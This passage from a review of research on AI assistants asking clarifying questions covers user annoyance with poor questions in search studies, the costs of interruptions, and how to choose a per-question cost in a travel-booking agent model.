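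The bias is small, but it matters most for people who have no preference and click something to get past the question. The assistant would then store a choice caused by the layout as the user's preference. A "no preference" option would avoid some of this, as would giving less weight to answers about features the user has never mentioned.

### Questions that annoy people

People mind some questions much more than others. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out search tasks, such as finding out about Bellevue, Washington, before a trip. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed several, while a poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Some participants saw no questions, some saw a question after every search, and others saw only questions of one quality.

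| Questions shown | Length of session | Time per relevant result found | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 seconds | 36 seconds | 3.33 |
| Only poor ones | 69 seconds | 32 seconds | 3.00 |
| Only middling ones | 56 seconds | 35 seconds | 3.63 |
| Only good ones | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 3.65 |
| One after every search | 102–109 seconds | 44–49 seconds | 3.17–3.32 |

The last row gives ranges because the results depended on which kinds of question people saw. People who saw only good questions searched for longer than those who saw none, but they found more per minute and were more satisfied. People who saw a question after every search found less per minute. Those who saw only poor questions weren't slowed down but were the least satisfied, which suggests that the questions annoyed them more than they wasted their time.

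These patterns are tentative because there were only four search tasks, and no row differed significantly from sessions without questions in session length or number of relevant results. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) report from another large user study that good questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones were harmful. The studies therefore disagree only about middling questions.

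Predicting which questions people will find useful is harder. Zamani and colleagues measured clicks and found that, among common types of question, "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?" attracted far more than "What would you like to know about…?" Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, used about 1,600 human ratings of Bing's questions and found nearly the reverse. In the only one of their two collections that has ratings for both questions, raters judged "What would you like to know about…?" to be good 94% of the time and "Who are you shopping for?" 57% of the time.

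Both papers conclude that specific questions are better than general ones, but they disagree about which questions are specific. Zamani and colleagues treat "What would you like to know about…?" as general because it could follow almost any search, while Rahmani and colleagues count it as a request for detail. Some ratings also look unstable. Raters judged "What are you trying to do?" good every time in one collection and never in the other, probably because there were few examples. Neither clicks nor ratings show whether an answer improved the search, so these studies are weak evidence about how to word a question.

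Zamani and colleagues looked for signs of frustration, such as leaving a result quickly or rephrasing the search. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the clarifying question than in Bing searches overall. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing shows no question for many searches. The people who chose to answer may also have differed from those who didn't.

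Poor questions are relatively little burden in a search engine, because people can ignore them. In the Bellevue study, participants clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions but only 26% of the poor ones. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a web searcher can skip the question and go straight to the results, whereas a spoken system must either ask or answer at each step. A chatbot that replies only with a question is closer to the spoken system, so a poor question probably burdens its user more. If the chatbot puts the question below a provisional answer, the user can skip it, as on a search page.

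Other findings may carry over to chat more easily. People who typed their Bing search as a full question were 64% more likely to use the clarification than other searchers, and chatbot users often write in full sentences. Searchers were also about twice as likely to use it when they had named a topic but not which aspect of it they wanted than when a word had several meanings. Zamani and colleagues say the likely reason is that the top results often already cover the most common meaning. This is mildly encouraging for questions about preferences, because stating a preference is more like choosing an aspect than settling the meaning of a word.

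### Interruptions

The participants in these experiments were already sitting in front of the system, but a question from a booking agent may interrupt a traveller who is writing a report.

Research on interruptions long predates such agents. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) summarises earlier experiments in which interruptions typically slowed people down, led to more errors and worsened their mood, and waiting for a better moment reduced the harm. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that the gap between two tasks should be a better moment because the person has finished one task and hasn't yet turned their attention to the next.

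In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey divided people's tasks into steps, predicted how mentally demanding each moment would be and interrupted at different points. They found that the timing affected people's emotional state and how favourably they viewed the source of the interruption. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages were especially disruptive when people were scanning quickly for something, and that a message early in a search was more likely than a late one to make them forget what they were looking for.

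None of these experiments involved an AI system asking about the person's own request. Bailey and Konstan, for example, interrupted people with news headlines and reasoning about the stock market. A question about a trip is probably easier to answer just after the traveller has requested the trip, while they are still thinking about it. Twenty minutes later, the same question interrupts something else. That is another reason to settle the goal at the start, besides the work an agent can waste by asking late. If a less urgent question comes up during the job, the agent could save it until the traveller next checks in, and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

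### Choosing a value for c

Most simulations apply the same penalty, c, to every question. Evidence from people suggests that c should rise with the number of questions and be higher when a question is irrelevant or interrupts other work. Wrong answers already lower the value of information, so a developer who also added them to c would count them twice.

Less careful checking needs a term of its own, because the harm depends on the stakes. Suppose that a booking breaks one of the traveller's requirements with probability e, that missing the error loses L, and that asking a question lowers the chance of the traveller catching it by δ. The expected cost is

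$$e \times \delta \times L$$

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions left a larger share of the faulty paragraphs unchanged, by 9 percentage points, and named a smaller share of the errors, by 8 points. Neither difference was significant on its own, so a δ of 0.1 is only a rough guess. If one booking in ten has an error and missing it loses 8, the expected loss from asking is 0.08, which is small compared with a c of 1. For the job interview, where every utility is ten times as large, the expected loss rises to 0.8, but c stays at 1 because the question takes no longer to read. A truthful answer is worth 30 on that trip, so the assistant should still ask, but it should also check the booking more carefully itself.

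Satisfaction would be a misleading way to set c. People who answered questions in that experiment were more satisfied and accepted more recommendations, including faulty ones. A developer who relied on those two measures would set c below zero and have the assistant ask too many questions. Better measures would be the total time (including time spent answering), the quality of the final result and the number of remaining errors. The comparison should include both an assistant that asks often and one that rarely asks, as in the CollabLLM study.

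*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the trade-off between burdening users and representing their preferences. Because one preference often predicts another, an assistant can infer some answers and ask fewer questions. But these inferences can be systematically biased, and in the model, asking reduces the bias. Everyone who is asked a question has to spend time on it, while much of the benefit may go to people with unusual tastes, so an average across users can hide who benefits.

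Nobody has yet measured how many seconds of a traveller's time are worth one unit of flight quality. The assistant often doesn't need to know the exact figure. With H1 at 0.6, a reliable answer about price and stops is worth 3, so any c below 3 leads to the same decision, whether c is 0.2 or 2. The exact value of c matters much more if the traveller often answers wrongly and the question is worth only 1.5.
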